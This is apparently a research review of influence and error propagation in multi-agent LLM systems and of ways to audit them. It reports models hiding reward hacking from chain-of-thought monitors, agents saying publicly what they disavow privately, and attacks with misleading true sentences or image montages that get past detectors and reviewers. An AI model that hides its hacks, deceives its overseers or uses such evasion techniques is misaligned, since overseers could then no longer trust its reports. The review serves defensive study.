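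Influence can persist in a group that keeps talking. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each agent usually settles at a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions, so one bad starting opinion can keep some weight permanently. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an extreme case in which one agent never changes its opinion and the others have no attachment to their starting opinions. The whole connected group then ends up with the stubborn agent's opinion, even if the others give that agent little weight, although it takes longer.

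Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to ten-round discussions in groups of four to eight agents, where one agent in each group defended a wrong answer. Across six language models, the fitted model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs. When they fitted it to the early rounds and used it to predict the last three, it explained between 77% and 97%.

These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because a forecast of no change will also score well if beliefs change little from round to round. Pokharel and Dantu avoided this problem in their medical discussions by predicting the changes in belief rather than the beliefs themselves. On runs outside the fitting data, the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in these changes. It also cannot explain how the Llama agents' probabilities rose above their highest starting value.

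In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for such failures. They simulated groups of 30 agents arguing about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and fitted several versions of the model. Including attachment to the starting opinion hardly helped, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. Adding a constant pull towards one opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, reduced the error in the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

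Some of that pull may come from how the researchers scored the posts. The agents also had less reason to hold on to their starting opinions than to a judgement based on evidence, because the prompts had assigned those opinions. If the pull is real, however, an influence can fade because agents return to the view their model produces by default. An influence in the same direction as that default might then not fade at all.

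### Influence in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a test with networks of 18 to 42 agents. Each agent read a feed of posts and could write, comment, repost, like or follow. One agent, the persuader, had instructions to argue for a policy such as a carbon tax. In half of the runs, a second persuader argued against it. The researchers combined these two settings with five network layouts taken from Twitter, four models, 55 policy statements and two random seeds, which gave 4,400 runs.

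After each of the ten rounds, the other agents answered a stance probe, a fixed multiple-choice question with seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers calculated a stance between 0 and 1 from the options' token probabilities. An exposure log recorded which agent saw which post, who wrote it and how it arrived. This log let them distinguish direct exposure, where an agent reads the persuader's own post, from peer exposure, where another agent passes on the persuader's position.

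They then estimated how much an agent's stance changed in a round for each additional exposure of either kind. The table gives the range across the four models for runs with two persuaders.

| Source of the position | Direct exposure | Peer exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader for the policy | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Persuader against the policy | −0.0037 to −0.0069 | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

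One post made little difference, but agents had about 50 direct exposures to each side over a run. Together, these were associated with shifts of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. Exposure through peers was generally much more weakly associated with shifts, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where reading the opponent's position from a peer was associated with about as large a shift as reading it from the opponent.

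These are associations, not causal effects, because the researchers did not assign exposure at random. An agent that is already starting to agree with a persuader may follow it and then see more of its posts, so exposure would predict a change that had begun before those extra posts. The researchers also based each agent's starting stance on its position in the network relative to the persuaders, and that position affects what the agent reads.

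To test the estimates, the researchers added controls for the agent, the round, the network, the topic and the agent's previous stance. The direct associations kept the same sign in all four models. The association for peer exposure to the opponent lost statistical significance under one set of controls and regained it under another, so the evidence for influence through peers is weaker.

With one persuader, the associations were close to zero and had no consistent direction, but many agents still moved towards the persuader. The prompts may explain some of this movement. They described an agent with an assigned stance of 0.1 as neutral, but a neutral answer to the probe scores 0.5, so an agent's measured stance could have risen without any persuasion.

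In the densest network, 22% to 52% of agents moved clearly towards a lone persuader, compared with 69% to 83% in the other networks. This difference may not be due to density alone, because nearly all agents in the densest network started out in agreement and so had less room to move.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers kept the network and the agents the same but reversed the policy statement. In three of the four combinations of model and setting, the average stance then moved in the opposite direction. The persuaders' arguments therefore seem to have mattered more than their places in the network.

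### When an error grows

In other experiments, a single input spread to almost the whole group. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about moving a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six multi-agent frameworks they tested, every agent eventually adopted the error, and a reviewer in the group did not reliably stop it.

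In the two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. When the error began with a worker, the adoption rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread of an error much like that of a disease. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the error in a given round from a neighbour that holds it, and let δ be the chance that an agent drops it. While few agents hold the error, it grows if

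β × ρ > δ.

The number ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections can multiply a signal. If every agent reads four others, ρ is 4. For networks without a central agent, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With four neighbours per agent, βρ would be 1.48, about 60 times δ.

This condition does not explain how errors spread in a one-way pipeline. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero, but the error still moved from one agent to the next in the chain-shaped frameworks. In a pipeline, the spread depends more on the chance that each handoff passes on the error. If that chance is 92%, the error survives two handoffs 85% of the time.

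The apparent authority of a message also matters. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. A bare claim usually reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. When they presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it did so in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The outdated notice may have spread so well partly because it was in an agent's instructions.

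Errors can also become harder to catch as they move downstream. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that the chance of an error going undetected rises from 24.6% at an early handoff to 89.3% at the last. A check at the end of the pipeline reduced the share of surviving errors only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier agents had removed the information needed for the check.

### When a group loses its evidence

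*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information disappears during group discussion. Its framework, DelibTrace, breaks the background of a question into short factual statements and marks as critical those that could change the answer. It divides the facts among agents with different starting stances and checks which still appear in their messages after each round. The questions came from 710 moral dilemmas on Reddit and 1,044 news articles.

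After three rounds, up to 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message. Rewriting an answer several times can lose details even without a discussion, so Wan and colleagues also tested agents that did not interact. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they worked alone and 67.8% when they all read one another's messages. The other two models, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, lost less, between 22% and 38%.

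Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the critical facts in the news questions, compared with 36% for groups of three GPT versions. Most of this improvement may come from including Gemini and Qwen rather than from mixing models. In fully connected groups of a single model, GPT-4.1 kept 32%, Gemini 65% and Qwen 72%, an average of 56%.

The agents' stances became more alike as the facts disappeared. The majority stance matched the answer the underlying model gave on its own in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the type of discussion. An unrelated yes-or-no answer would match about half the time, so the pull towards the model's default was modest in some settings. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, stances under two opposing persuaders also ended close to the answer the model gave without any discussion.

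A false claim given to one agent can reach the group's final output while evidence against it is lost. Wan and colleagues gave one agent misinformation about a news story and gave the others true but partial evidence. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 had recognized every false item when it could read the complete article. The share of critical facts that survived fell from 46.5% without the misinformed agent to 19.3% with it.

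### What makes the difference

These results are hard to compare directly because Hsu and colleagues measured an average stance, Xie and colleagues counted agents that used a claim, and Wan and colleagues counted facts in messages. No experiment has varied all the likely causes together.

How far an influence travels probably depends partly on the receiver's own evidence. Every agent in the Taiwanese chains had the full official evidence and could return to it, whereas an agent that reads an outdated notice about a data source may have nothing to compare it with. Evidence is not always enough, though, since the receivers in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* had it and still followed wrong messages. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates separately how a correct sender and an incorrect sender change the receiver's risk of error.

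Repetition is another likely cause. Each agent in a chain receives one message, whereas an agent in a network may meet the same claim several times. With Xie and colleagues' estimate of 0.37, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting an error from one neighbour. If four neighbours hold the error and act independently, the chance is

1 − 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.84.

An engineer can also test a particular system instead of relying on general rules. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and combined the results to predict how errors would spread through the whole system. They tested six workflows with three Qwen models. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured outcomes (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for direct regression. The retailer could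 do something similar by altering the input to the Reader, the Analyst and the Decider in turn and recording how much of each change reaches that agent's output.

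## Do the agents' stated reasons show what influenced them?

When the Decider answers "do not renew", it can also explain why. An auditor might look for the influence in that explanation, since an agent that relied on customer comments should repeat something from them or mention them. Reading transcripts takes little effort and requires no further runs, but it works only if influenced agents usually show signs of the influence in what they write.

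An agent can only mention what it has seen, so the Decider cannot name comments that reach it only through the Analyst's summary. Reading transcripts is most likely to reveal a source's influence when the agent read that source itself, as the first agent in each Taiwanese recall chain did with the ten Threads comments.

### Few reasons repeat what the agent read

Hsu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify whether each agent's reason restated a specific claim from any of the ten comments. The model was given the comments and one reason at a time, but not the agent's stance or whether the agent had read the comments. It had to quote the words that restated a claim. Of the 288 reasons from first agents that had read the mostly pro-recall comments, 14 (4.9%) restated a claim. The stances that came with the other 274 were still 0.147 further towards recall than in the matched runs.

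The average shift across all 288 agents was +0.171, so the 14 that restated a claim must have moved by about +0.64 on average. Restating a claim was therefore a sign of unusually strong influence, but about 82% of the total shift came from agents whose reasons contained no claim that an auditor could match.

The judge may have missed some traces. Its instructions were to ignore mere agreement with the comments and any argument an agent could have taken from the official evidence. Suppose a comment attacks an official over a court case that Wikipedia also describes. After reading the comment, an agent might give the case more weight and mention it in its stated reason, but the judge would not count that as a trace. An auditor would have the same difficulty, because the reason would look like a fair use of the official evidence. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the three models tested, and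 no human annotators checked its decisions. Even if it missed half of the restated claims, the true rate would be only about 10%.

GPT-4.1 also rated the tone of each reason from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average fell from −0.032 without the comments to −0.128 with them, and tone became more negative in 28 of the 32 cases. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments moved the agents through tone rather than argument. But the tone may have followed from the stance, because an agent that has come to favour removing an official has more criticism to write. GPT-4.1 was told to rate tone separately from stance, but it may not have done so.

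A fall of about 0.1 on a scale that spans two points is too small to detect in a single reason. The effect may also be specific to certain models. Hsu and colleagues found that extreme comments made Claude's reasons more negative than mild ones did, but found no such effect on GPT's or Gemini's.

There was no detectable change in how certain the wording was (p = 0.08). If the comments had no effect on certainty, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, but with only 32 cases, the test could easily have missed a modest change.

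The answer format may partly explain why the reasons revealed so little. Each agent had to give its stance, then its confidence and then its reason. A language model writes from left to right, so unless an agent had reasoned privately beforehand, it committed to a stance before it began writing the reason. The written reason could not have produced the stance, though it may defend it well.

### Agents rarely announce a change of mind

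In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, researchers used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to label persuaders' messages with psychologist Robert Cialdini's six types of appeal: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. By the second and third rounds, 94.0% of the other agents' messages shared a type of appeal with an earlier message from a persuader. Only 0.18% stated that the agent had reversed its view, while 12.4% expressed a softer position and 0.11% a harder one.

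The 94.0% is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because some of the overlap would occur anyway. About 75% of the persuaders' messages contained an appeal to commitment. If messages were independent, the chance that at least one of a persuader's first two contained such an appeal would be

1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.94.

Any agent that then appealed to commitment, for whatever reason, would count as echoing the persuader. A comparison with agents that had not read the persuader's messages would show how much of the overlap was due to influence. The labels seem fairly reliable, since two human annotators judged 87.3% of them correct, but they checked only the labels on persuaders' messages.

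The low rate of stated reversals is more informative, but it shouldn't be compared with 100%, because an agent that changes sides needs to announce it only once. If half of the agents changed sides and each announced it once in ten messages, 5% of all messages would state a reversal, but the observed rate was far lower.

However, the prompts gave agents little reason to announce a change of view. Each prompt described the agent's current stance, for example that it somewhat agreed with the policy. After a shift, the prompt described the new stance and didn't mention the old one. Agents that keep a record of their earlier views might announce changes more often.

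Even the persuaders' plans did not reliably match what they wrote. Each persuader stated its plan before acting, and only 72.7% of the types of appeal in these plans appeared in the messages. Persuaders planned to use social proof, such as pointing to wide support, in 84.8% of messages but did so in 49.6%. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* also reports that likes, reposts and follows did not make up for the missing appeals. An auditor who wants to know what the other agents read therefore needs the messages as well as the plans.

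### Public answers and private ones

What an agent writes can also depend on who will read it. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of ten models in conversations between two agents. The agents discussed a promotion at work, endorsing a political bill or submitting a research manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer off the record, which the prompt described as confidential, and one in public. Only the public answer became part of the conversation.

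In some runs, the prompt added background that gave one agent something to lose by disagreeing with its partner, or something to gain by agreeing, but never told it to agree. The agent's public and off-the-record answers took different sides in 39.9% of turns with this background, compared with 2.8% without it. When the background instead supported the agent's assigned role, the rate was 0.5%, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the increase.

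Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers diverged in 92.0% of turns when the background described a past favour or similar history, compared with 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. One smaller Gemini model's answers never diverged when the background concerned the future. In a promotion case, an agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and added that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient. An auditor who read only its public answers would have been misled about why it agreed.

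Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that an off-the-record answer is another output written for a different audience, not privileged access to a model's beliefs. A promise of confidentiality may encourage a model to voice doubts. The comparison shows that the audience changed the answer, but not which answer better reflects how the model reached its decision.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In the experiment, groups of ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the remaining agents for its answer in a separate call that the group could not see.

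The share of these agents that ended with the false answer rose from 0.6% without an attacker to 60.5% with three attackers. Across all turns after the false claim had appeared in those groups, agents gave the false answer privately 51.6% of the time but endorsed it publicly only 19.7% of the time. The table shows what they wrote in public when their private answer was false.

| Public response to the false claim | Share of turns |
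|---|---|
| Ignored it | 36.6% |
| Endorsed it | 34.3% |
| Hedged | 21.2% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% |
| Wrote something unrelated | 0.5% |

One question was where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The right answer was Amsterdam, but the attackers insisted on Orchies. One agent privately answered "Orchies" before and after a round, but in its public message it only asked why the group's answers differed. An auditor who read that message would probably have thought the agent was neutral.

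Part of the gap comes from the method, because the private question required an answer and the chat did not. But agents that privately gave the right answer rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, nearly twice the rate at which agents that privately gave the false answer endorsed it. When Huang and colleagues asked instead for the agents' own view, 86.4% of the false private answers stayed the same, so most were probably not just reports of what the group had said. A language model labeled the public messages and may have missed some implicit endorsements.

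The two experiments put different kinds of pressure on the agents. One gave an agent a reason to please its partner, and the other repeatedly showed an agent a false factual claim. Public agreement can therefore overstate how much an agent was influenced in one system and understate it in another, so an auditor cannot correct every transcript in the same way.

Engineers can easily record private answers. The prompt in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) has each agent give a private and a public answer on separate lines of the same reply. This record can show roughly when an agent's answer changed, which narrows down the messages that might have caused the change.

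### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a reason written afterwards, this text can affect the answer. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

In the classic test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often followed such hints but gave other reasons for their answers. In similar tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, models trained to reason at length also usually left out the hints they had used.

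Training can change how often a model mentions a cue that influenced its answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel and Turpin) describes experiments in which models were rewarded for following cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. The models learned to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for A that did not mention the cue. Models that had also been trained to acknowledge cues still learned to exploit them, but almost always admitted it.

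Other training can teach a model to leave such things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

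To estimate roughly what this means for someone who reads the reasoning, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted admitted hacks would show a 10% improvement, even though hacking had become more common and unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled. The 61% fall is larger because it measures how often certain terms appeared rather than how many hacks the model admitted. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

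A company needs to do more than avoid such penalties. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result from a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Models trained with this penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's style while the reward still favoured the hack.

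Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewards can encourage motivated reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning itself. If a line of thought leads to a rewarded action, training can reinforce both, even if the thought isn't an honest account of the situation. This argument about incentives is theoretical and doesn't establish how often current models reason this way.

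These experiments mostly concern hints and shortcuts, and their results may not apply to messages from other agents. The Decider is instructed to use the Analyst's summary, so its stated reasons will probably mention it. But they may leave out the effect of the summary's wording, because the model may treat that wording as part of the facts. If the word "persistent" tips the Decider towards dropping the supplier, its reasoning may discuss the persistent complaints at length without considering whether the word "scattered" would have changed the decision.

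### When silence is evidence

Written reasoning is still among the best sources of evidence about what a model is doing. *CoT Monitoring* reports that using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on coding tasks could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than watching its actions and outputs alone. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google uses the same method with newer models and calls it one of its most effective monitoring techniques. Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks.

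Reasoning is probably most informative when an agent needs to write it down to complete the task. If the Decider cannot calculate what a year of late deliveries cost the retailer without writing down the steps, its reasoning will probably include the delivery figures it used, and a wrong figure from the Analyst would then be visible. But the Decider can choose between "renew" and "do not renew" without any written steps, so its reasoning might not show that the tone of the summary slightly influenced the choice. Taking a stance on a recall is a similar judgement, which makes the recall experiment a hard test for transcript reading.

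How much a missing mention proves depends on two rates: how often influenced agents mention the source, and how often other agents mention it anyway. If an auditor initially gives influence a 50% chance, Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after finding no mention:

(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + (1 − f)),

where m is the mention rate among influenced agents and f is the rate among the others.

| Influenced agents that mention the source | Other agents that mention it | Chance of influence after no mention |
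|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% | 0% | 47% |

An agent's silence about an influence is good evidence against it if influenced agents mention it 90% of the time, but barely changes the probability of influence if they mention it only 10% of the time. The last row is probably closest to the recall experiment. The experiment's 4.9% mention rate covers every agent that read the comments, including any that weren't swayed, so the rate among influenced agents may have been somewhat higher.

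A mention can also mislead, because an agent can cite evidence and then decide against it, as the receivers did in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. A mention shows that the agent had access to the material and chose to write about it, but not that the material changed its decision.

An auditor therefore has to know a system's mention rate before treating its silence about a factor as evidence that the factor had no influence. An engineer can estimate the rate by giving the Decider summaries known to change its answer and counting how often its reasoning mentions what changed it. The estimate applies only to similar inputs, because a model that reliably reports a wrong delivery figure may never report the effect of a loaded adjective. The engineer would have to measure the rate again after changing the model or prompt.

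## Why do detectors miss influence that looks like ordinary content?

An agent's stated reasons often leave out what influenced it, so a company may prefer to screen material before an agent reads it and watch each run for signs of trouble. Many screening tools look for prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent should treat as data. For example, a customer comment might tell the Reader to ignore its task and report a defect. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller et al., 2026) notes that such an instruction has to specify the output it is meant to produce, so a filter on the messages between agents can detect it. Other known attacks use odd strings of text to push a model towards an answer, but these depend on exact wording and usually fail once an agent paraphrases them.

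Other safeguards monitor the run rather than the text. In current multi-agent frameworks, these mainly check whether the software is working, according to Mazhar and colleagues. They react when a tool fails, an output has the wrong format, an agent retries too often or a run costs too much.

Ordinary customer comments can move the Decider by 20 points without triggering any of these checks. They have no adversarial signature (a feature that marks an input as an attack), and they don't disrupt the run. The Reader opens them as it should and produces notes in the usual format.

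### Normal steps and a wrong answer

Accidental errors can also get past such checks. Mazhar and colleagues compared 614 pairs of clean and faulty runs on 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions for AI assistants. Each task had a file attached, such as a spreadsheet, report, image or recording. A coordinator chose which specialist agent would work next, and the agents put their results in a common workspace. The researchers put the faults into the extracted text or table rather than the original file, because extraction errors are more common than damaged files.

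To compare the steps in two runs, they reduced each event to a few details, such as which agent the coordinator chose, which tool an agent used and whether the tool worked. They left out the wording, which can vary between two sound runs. They calculated the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing this by the length of the longer sequence gives a score between 0 (the same steps) and 1 (completely different).

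Suppose a clean run of the supplier pipeline has four steps, and a run with a badly extracted comment file has six.

| Clean run | Faulty run |
|---|---|
| Read comments | Read comments |
| | Read comments again |
| Summarize | Summarize |
| | Check figures |
| Open contract file | Open contract file |
| Decide | Decide |

Two insertions turn the first sequence into the second, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. Suppose instead that the extraction program accidentally drops every five-star comment. The agents take the same four steps as in the clean run, so the score is 0, even though the summary now describes only the less satisfied customers.

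Clean runs also differ a little from one another. When Mazhar and colleagues repeated 20 tasks five times without a fault, the median score between runs was 0 and the mean was 0.05. The faulty runs fell into four groups.

| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steps almost unchanged | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Steps changed | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In one silent failure, a watermark on an image caused the agents to leave some fractions out of a list, although they followed the same route and used the same tools as in the clean run. In another task, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine. The agents repeated calculations and checked facts, then reached the same answer as in the clean run. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, but it means only that the answer matched the clean run's, which could itself be wrong.

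An alarm for changed steps would have caught 72% of the runs with a different outcome (39.9 out of 55.2), but half of its alarms would have been for runs that had recovered. Of the faulty runs whose steps stayed the same, 77% had a different outcome, so a normal-looking log should not reassure an auditor who already suspects a bad input.

In everyday use most runs probably contain no such fault. Suppose one run in ten does, and all the others look normal and end well. The risk that a fault has changed the outcome is then 5.5% before the auditor looks at the log, and

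0.0153 / (0.9 + 0.0198) = 1.7%

after the auditor finds that the steps were normal. The log is useful, but the calculation assumes that the auditor can compare each run with a clean run of the same task. Without one, the auditor can only judge whether the steps look typical.

Token use is an even poorer guide. Runs with silent failures used about as many tokens as clean runs, while runs that changed course and recovered typically used 1.5 times as many. The answer was wrong in 84% of runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens, and in 76% of runs that used less than 1.2 times the normal number.

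These rates varied by model. GPT-5-mini changed course and recovered in 48.6% of its runs, Llama in 35.4%, and Qwen in 38.3%. Mazhar and colleagues expect the exact figures to also vary with how a system organizes its agents, but they found the same four groups with all three models.

Checking the content can catch some errors that checking the steps would miss. In the researchers' example of a misread financial table, an agent calculated growth rates that exceeded the company's total revenue. A simple check for plausible values or correctly matched column headers would have rejected the table before any agent used it. If the extraction program had dropped the five-star comments, comparing the number of comments before and after extraction would have revealed the loss.

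### True statements that mislead

Comparing an extract with its source can expose an extraction error, but not a true statement chosen to mislead. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions about medical abstracts and on whether pieces of code were vulnerable. They left the original evidence in place and added one sentence that the source was meant to support. The sentence raised a limitation that made one step from the evidence to the right answer look weaker, without stating a wrong answer.

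In one case, a model correctly found a flaw that allowed HTML injection, the insertion of unwanted content into a web page. The researchers added a true note that another operation in the code stayed within its memory limits. The model then called the code safe with 0.98 confidence, although the flaw was still there.

The added sentences overturned an average of 54.9% of initially correct answers from commercial models and 80.0% from open-weight models. For these figures, the researchers tried up to ten sentences, one at a time, and counted a success if any of them worked. When they had to choose one sentence without seeing the model's response, they still overturned 26.8% of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct medical answers and 20.5% of its correct answers about code.

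Some answers would have changed even if the added sentences had not been misleading. In a smaller test with up to three attempts per question, misleading sentences overturned 46% of correct answers, while sentences that only restated the relevant facts overturned 19.5%. The difference of 26.5 percentage points is better evidence of the misleading content's effect than the headline figures are.

The researchers also asked a model to check whether the source supported each sentence and, separately, to find the added sentence without being told which it was. Of the added sentences that had misled GPT-5.6 Luna, 83.1% of the medical ones and 90.9% of those about code got past both checks. The model picked out the right sentence in only 7.5% of the medical cases, and it flagged 25.6% of clean medical inputs. However, the checker was GPT-5.6 Luna, which had also written the sentences, so a different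 model might have done better.

### Authentic images in a misleading order

A selection can mislead even when every item in it is accurate. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two photographs, one of residents waiting and one of a rescue boat leaving. Shown together without a picture of the evacuation that took place in between, they suggest that the rescuers abandoned the residents.

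The researchers took still images from 61 videos and wrote 544 claims that the full videos contradicted. For each claim, a team of agents selected and ordered 5 to 12 posts with authentic images and accurate captions to make the claim seem true. Twelve models that can interpret images then judged the claims.

| What the model received | False claims accepted, commercial models | False claims accepted, open-weight models |
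|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Images sampled from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| The misleading selection | 61.9% | 68.7% |

When the models accepted a false claim, their mean confidence was 0.83 in the commercial group and 0.89 in the open-weight group. Another model independently checked the selections and found that 92.65% met the rules on authentic images, faithful captions and limited influence from any single post. Selections that broke a rule could explain some of the misleading effect, but the acceptance rates are still 56.9% and 63.3% when only successes with valid selections are counted.

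In a test on sports videos, Claude Haiku 5.5 was barely better than guessing at distinguishing misleading selections of posts from honest ones when it inspected the posts one at a time. Its AUROC was 0.51, both for single images and for images with their captions. When it saw the whole sequence, its AUROC rose to 0.63. At the chosen threshold, it then caught 21.43% of the misleading selections and wrongly flagged 9.52% of the honest ones. The test covered only 42 misleading selections, and the improvement may have come partly from clues in the timestamps.

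Poor results are unsurprising, because the same photograph can appear in an honest sequence or a misleading one. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know what happened between the photographs. Similarly, a reader would need to see the unselected Threads comments to know how one-sided the ten selected for the Taiwanese experiment were.

### When a second agent reviews the first

A company might add a reviewer to catch such mistakes. *VisualMontage* describes a test of this on 72 false claims about emergencies. The same small Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, served as both the first agent and the reviewer. The reviewer always received the posts, and in some conditions it also received the first agent's verdict or full report.

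| What the reviewer received | False claims accepted | Accepted with confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts only | 73.61% | 73.61% |
| Posts and verdict | 69.44% | 30.56% |
| Posts, verdict, confidence and reasons | 68.06% | 68.06% |

The reviewer accepted 50 false claims when it saw only the first agent's verdict and 49 when it also saw that agent's confidence and reasons, but the share it accepted with high confidence more than doubled. The bare verdict seems to have made the reviewer less sure, and the full report made it sure again. If a company sent every decision with a confidence below 0.8 to a person, that person would have seen 28 of the 50 but none of the 49.

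Hu and colleagues suggest that a downstream agent may treat the first agent's reasoning as independent support. But the reasoning came from the same posts, so it added no evidence about the event.

Other reviewers did better. On the full set of 544 claims, review with the first agent's reports lowered acceptance of false claims for all 12 models. For GPT-6 Sol, whose reviewer was GPT-5.4, acceptance fell from 61.9% to 39.7%. In the best case, the reviewer still accepted 35.3% of false claims.

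A discussion between several agents can fail without any sign of an attack in their messages. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* describes debates among three different models that had all read a true but misleading sentence. By design, half of the teams started with the right answer and half with a wrong one. Debate turned 23.7% of the right teams wrong and only 4.7% of the wrong teams right, which raised the error rate from 50% to 59.5%. The sample contained only cases in which the sentence had already misled one of the models, so the result does not show that debate is usually harmful.

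The transcript of such a debate may look just as the designers intended, with agents reading one another's arguments and settling on an answer. An agent leaves the same kind of record whether it gives up a right answer or a wrong one. Even an auditor who knows which answer was right needs a controlled comparison to tell whether the agent followed the argument or merely the majority.

A warning can sometimes help without a detector. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas and goals that spread when one agent openly persuades others to adopt them. They did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. A retailer could not warn its agents against every idea they receive from each other, because the Decider is supposed to use the Analyst's findings.

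### Influence through unrelated text

In all of these cases, the text or images concern the question. But when one model trains on another's output, it can also pick up a preference from text unrelated to that preference, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal generated training data and a filter removed explicit references to the animal. A "student" model trained on the filtered data acquired the preference.

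Tang and colleagues tested how similar the teacher and student models have to be. They trained students on number sequences from biased teachers and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table covers small models from the Pythia family, except for the last row, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise in preference among them |
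|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was therefore real but usually small. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. With random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer. OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%, so frequencies are not the whole explanation.

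The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. With no system prompt in the test, it did so in about 13%, compared with 8.9% before training. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to a fixed model. But Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights, so LoRA is not always necessary.

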